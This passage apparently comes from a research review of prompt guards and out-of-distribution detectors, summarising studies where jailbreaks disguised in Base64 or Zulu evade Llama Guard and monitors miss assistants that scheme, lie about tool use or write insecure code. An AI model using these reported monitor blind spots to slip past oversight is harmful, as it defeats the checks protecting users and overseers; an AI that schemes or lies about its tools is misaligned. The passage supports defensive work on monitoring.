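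Domain-adversarial training raised average accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.4 percentage points, but its effects on individual datasets were large and unstable. Fomin tried six other remedies, including several ways of giving more weight to small datasets or rare categories. None improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Fomin tried to hide the source dataset from the probe by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified it before training. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, with a gain of 21 points on one collection of malicious emails and a loss of 34 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions barely changed the average. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so erasing one can damage the other.

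None of these experiments trained a classifier on perturbed prompts, so they don't show whether doing so would narrow the gap. Minor edits probably leave many shortcuts intact, since an email with two typos still looks like an email. Rewriting prompts from every source in many formats could weaken the link between format and label, but only if the developer rewrites both harmless and malicious prompts.

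### Adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also accept that the guard will misclassify some unfamiliar inputs and try to identify those inputs separately. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations that deliberately left out certain failures, then tested the guards on seven sets of those failures, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about using software tools. Their guards read the assistant's answer along with the prompt, so the jailbreak results are the most relevant to a prompt guard.

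They combined the guard with two kinds of detector. The first measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words of a conversation hard to predict. They trained this model on safe conversations only. The second measures how far the guard's internal activations $h$ are from those of safe training conversations, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

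where $\mu$ is the mean of the training activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and another a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 1 adds little to the distance in the first but is highly unusual in the second. Neither detector judges whether the content is harmful.

The combined score is

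$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harmful conversations, so they didn't tune it on unfamiliar kinds. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The table shows results for a guard based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last column uses 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

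| Monitor | Recall, familiar harm | Recall, jailbreaks | Average recall, seven unfamiliar sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 46.3% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 61.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 64.7% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 70.0% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

Adding both detectors raised recall on jailbreaks by 24 points. The average gain was only 7 points because every combination in the table caught less than 10% of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code or lied about its tools. Perplexity works poorly when only a few words are unusual, since the score is an average over the whole conversation.

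Combining detectors with a small guard can be as effective as a much larger guard. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard based on Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7% recall with both detectors, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. However, the combination based on Gemma 2 did worse with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion, possibly because Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for both.

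The Swahili results show the main drawback. A detector of unfamiliar text can't distinguish an unfamiliar attack from an unfamiliar language, and a 1% false-positive rate on familiar conversations doesn't predict how it will handle either. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic were in Swahili, flagging 98.4% of that traffic would nearly double the overall false-positive rate, from about 1% to 2%, and would block almost every Swahili speaker. Perplexity alone provided more than half of the average gain in recall, with far fewer of these false alarms.

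When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector, false positives on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the seven harmful sets stayed at 44.8%. A developer who notices such a mistake can therefore correct it with a few examples. But once Swahili counts as normal, the detector might also stop flagging harmful requests in Swahili, and the seven harmful sets do not test for this.

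More varied training data could make a separate detector less necessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a single guard on the original data plus six of the seven harmful sets, then measured its recall on the seventh. They compared it with six separate guards, each trained on the original data and one of those six sets, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six guards flagged it. Recall on scheming, in which the assistant reasons about a hidden malicious plan, was 82% for the single guard and 58% for the separate guards. On secret tool use, the figures were 41% and 24%. The single guard did worse on jailbreaks, catching 61% against 69%.

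Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training helps with some failures, but not reliably. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six separate guards may flag a different 1% of familiar harmless conversations, so together they could have a false-positive rate of up to 6%. Varied training might look better at equal false-positive rates.

### Learning from detected attacks

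*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), from the group that developed DecipherGuard, describes a system that uses a detector to decide when a guard should learn something new. The system is intended for services such as a toll-road company's customer assistant. The group had found that Llama Guard 8B caught 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% after they disguised the same prompts with three different jailbreaks.

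AdaptiveGuard starts from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and works as follows:

1. Train it to classify about 19,000 short prompts as safe or unsafe.
2. During the same training, use another 17,176 jailbreak prompts to teach it to separate ordinary prompts from unusual ones.
3. In use, measure the Mahalanobis distance from each new prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt. If even the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, treat the prompt as OOD.
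4. Update the guard on that prompt with LoRA.

The second step uses an energy score. For logits $z_i$ and a temperature of 1, the energy is $-\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$. Logits of 4 and −2 give an energy of about −4.0, while logits of 0.5 and 0.2 give about −1.1. The training loss pushes the energy of ordinary prompts below one limit and the energy of jailbreaks above another, so the guard learns to produce large logits for familiar prompts and small ones for unusual prompts.

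Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 prompts disguised with ten attacks and on 954 ordinary prompts. It found 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were in fact disguised. Together, these figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary ones. (The paper later gives the number of detected jailbreaks as 992, which would be 94.5%.)

They then updated the guard one prompt at a time and counted how many it caught out of 50 other prompts disguised with the same attack. The guard reached its best recall after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, although the hardest attack took 38. When they updated one guard on all ten attacks in sequence, it caught every test prompt from each attack after training on that attack. They did not test whether it still caught the earlier attacks after learning the later ones.

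These results show that a few examples can teach a small guard to flag a particular disguise. The evidence that it can discover new disguises by itself is weaker. Yang and colleagues had already trained the detector on over 17,000 jailbreaks, and they don't report how closely these resembled the ten test attacks. They also limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, so the detector could partly rely on length if the disguised prompts were usually longer. The update tests used only prompts the detector had already found, which leaves out attacks that both the guard and the detector would miss.

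Every unusual prompt in the tests was also harmful. The researchers describe no step in which a person or another model labels a detected prompt before the guard learns from it. In real traffic, the detector would also pick up harmless Base64 strings and harmless questions in Zulu, since both formats appear among the ten attacks. If the system treated these as attacks, a couple of updates might make it block them all.

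Yang and colleagues checked whether the updates hurt performance on ordinary prompts, and F1 stayed at about 85%. But 640 of the 954 ordinary prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 80.3% for the unsafe class. When they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the guard caught every disguised prompt, and its F1 on ordinary prompts was 80.0%. If the paper reports F1 for the unsafe class, that guard may have been flagging nearly everything.

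The LoRA version scores better, at 85%, but that score does not determine its false-positive rate. On the same assumption, the rate would be 3% if the guard's recall were 75%, and 44% if its recall were 90%.
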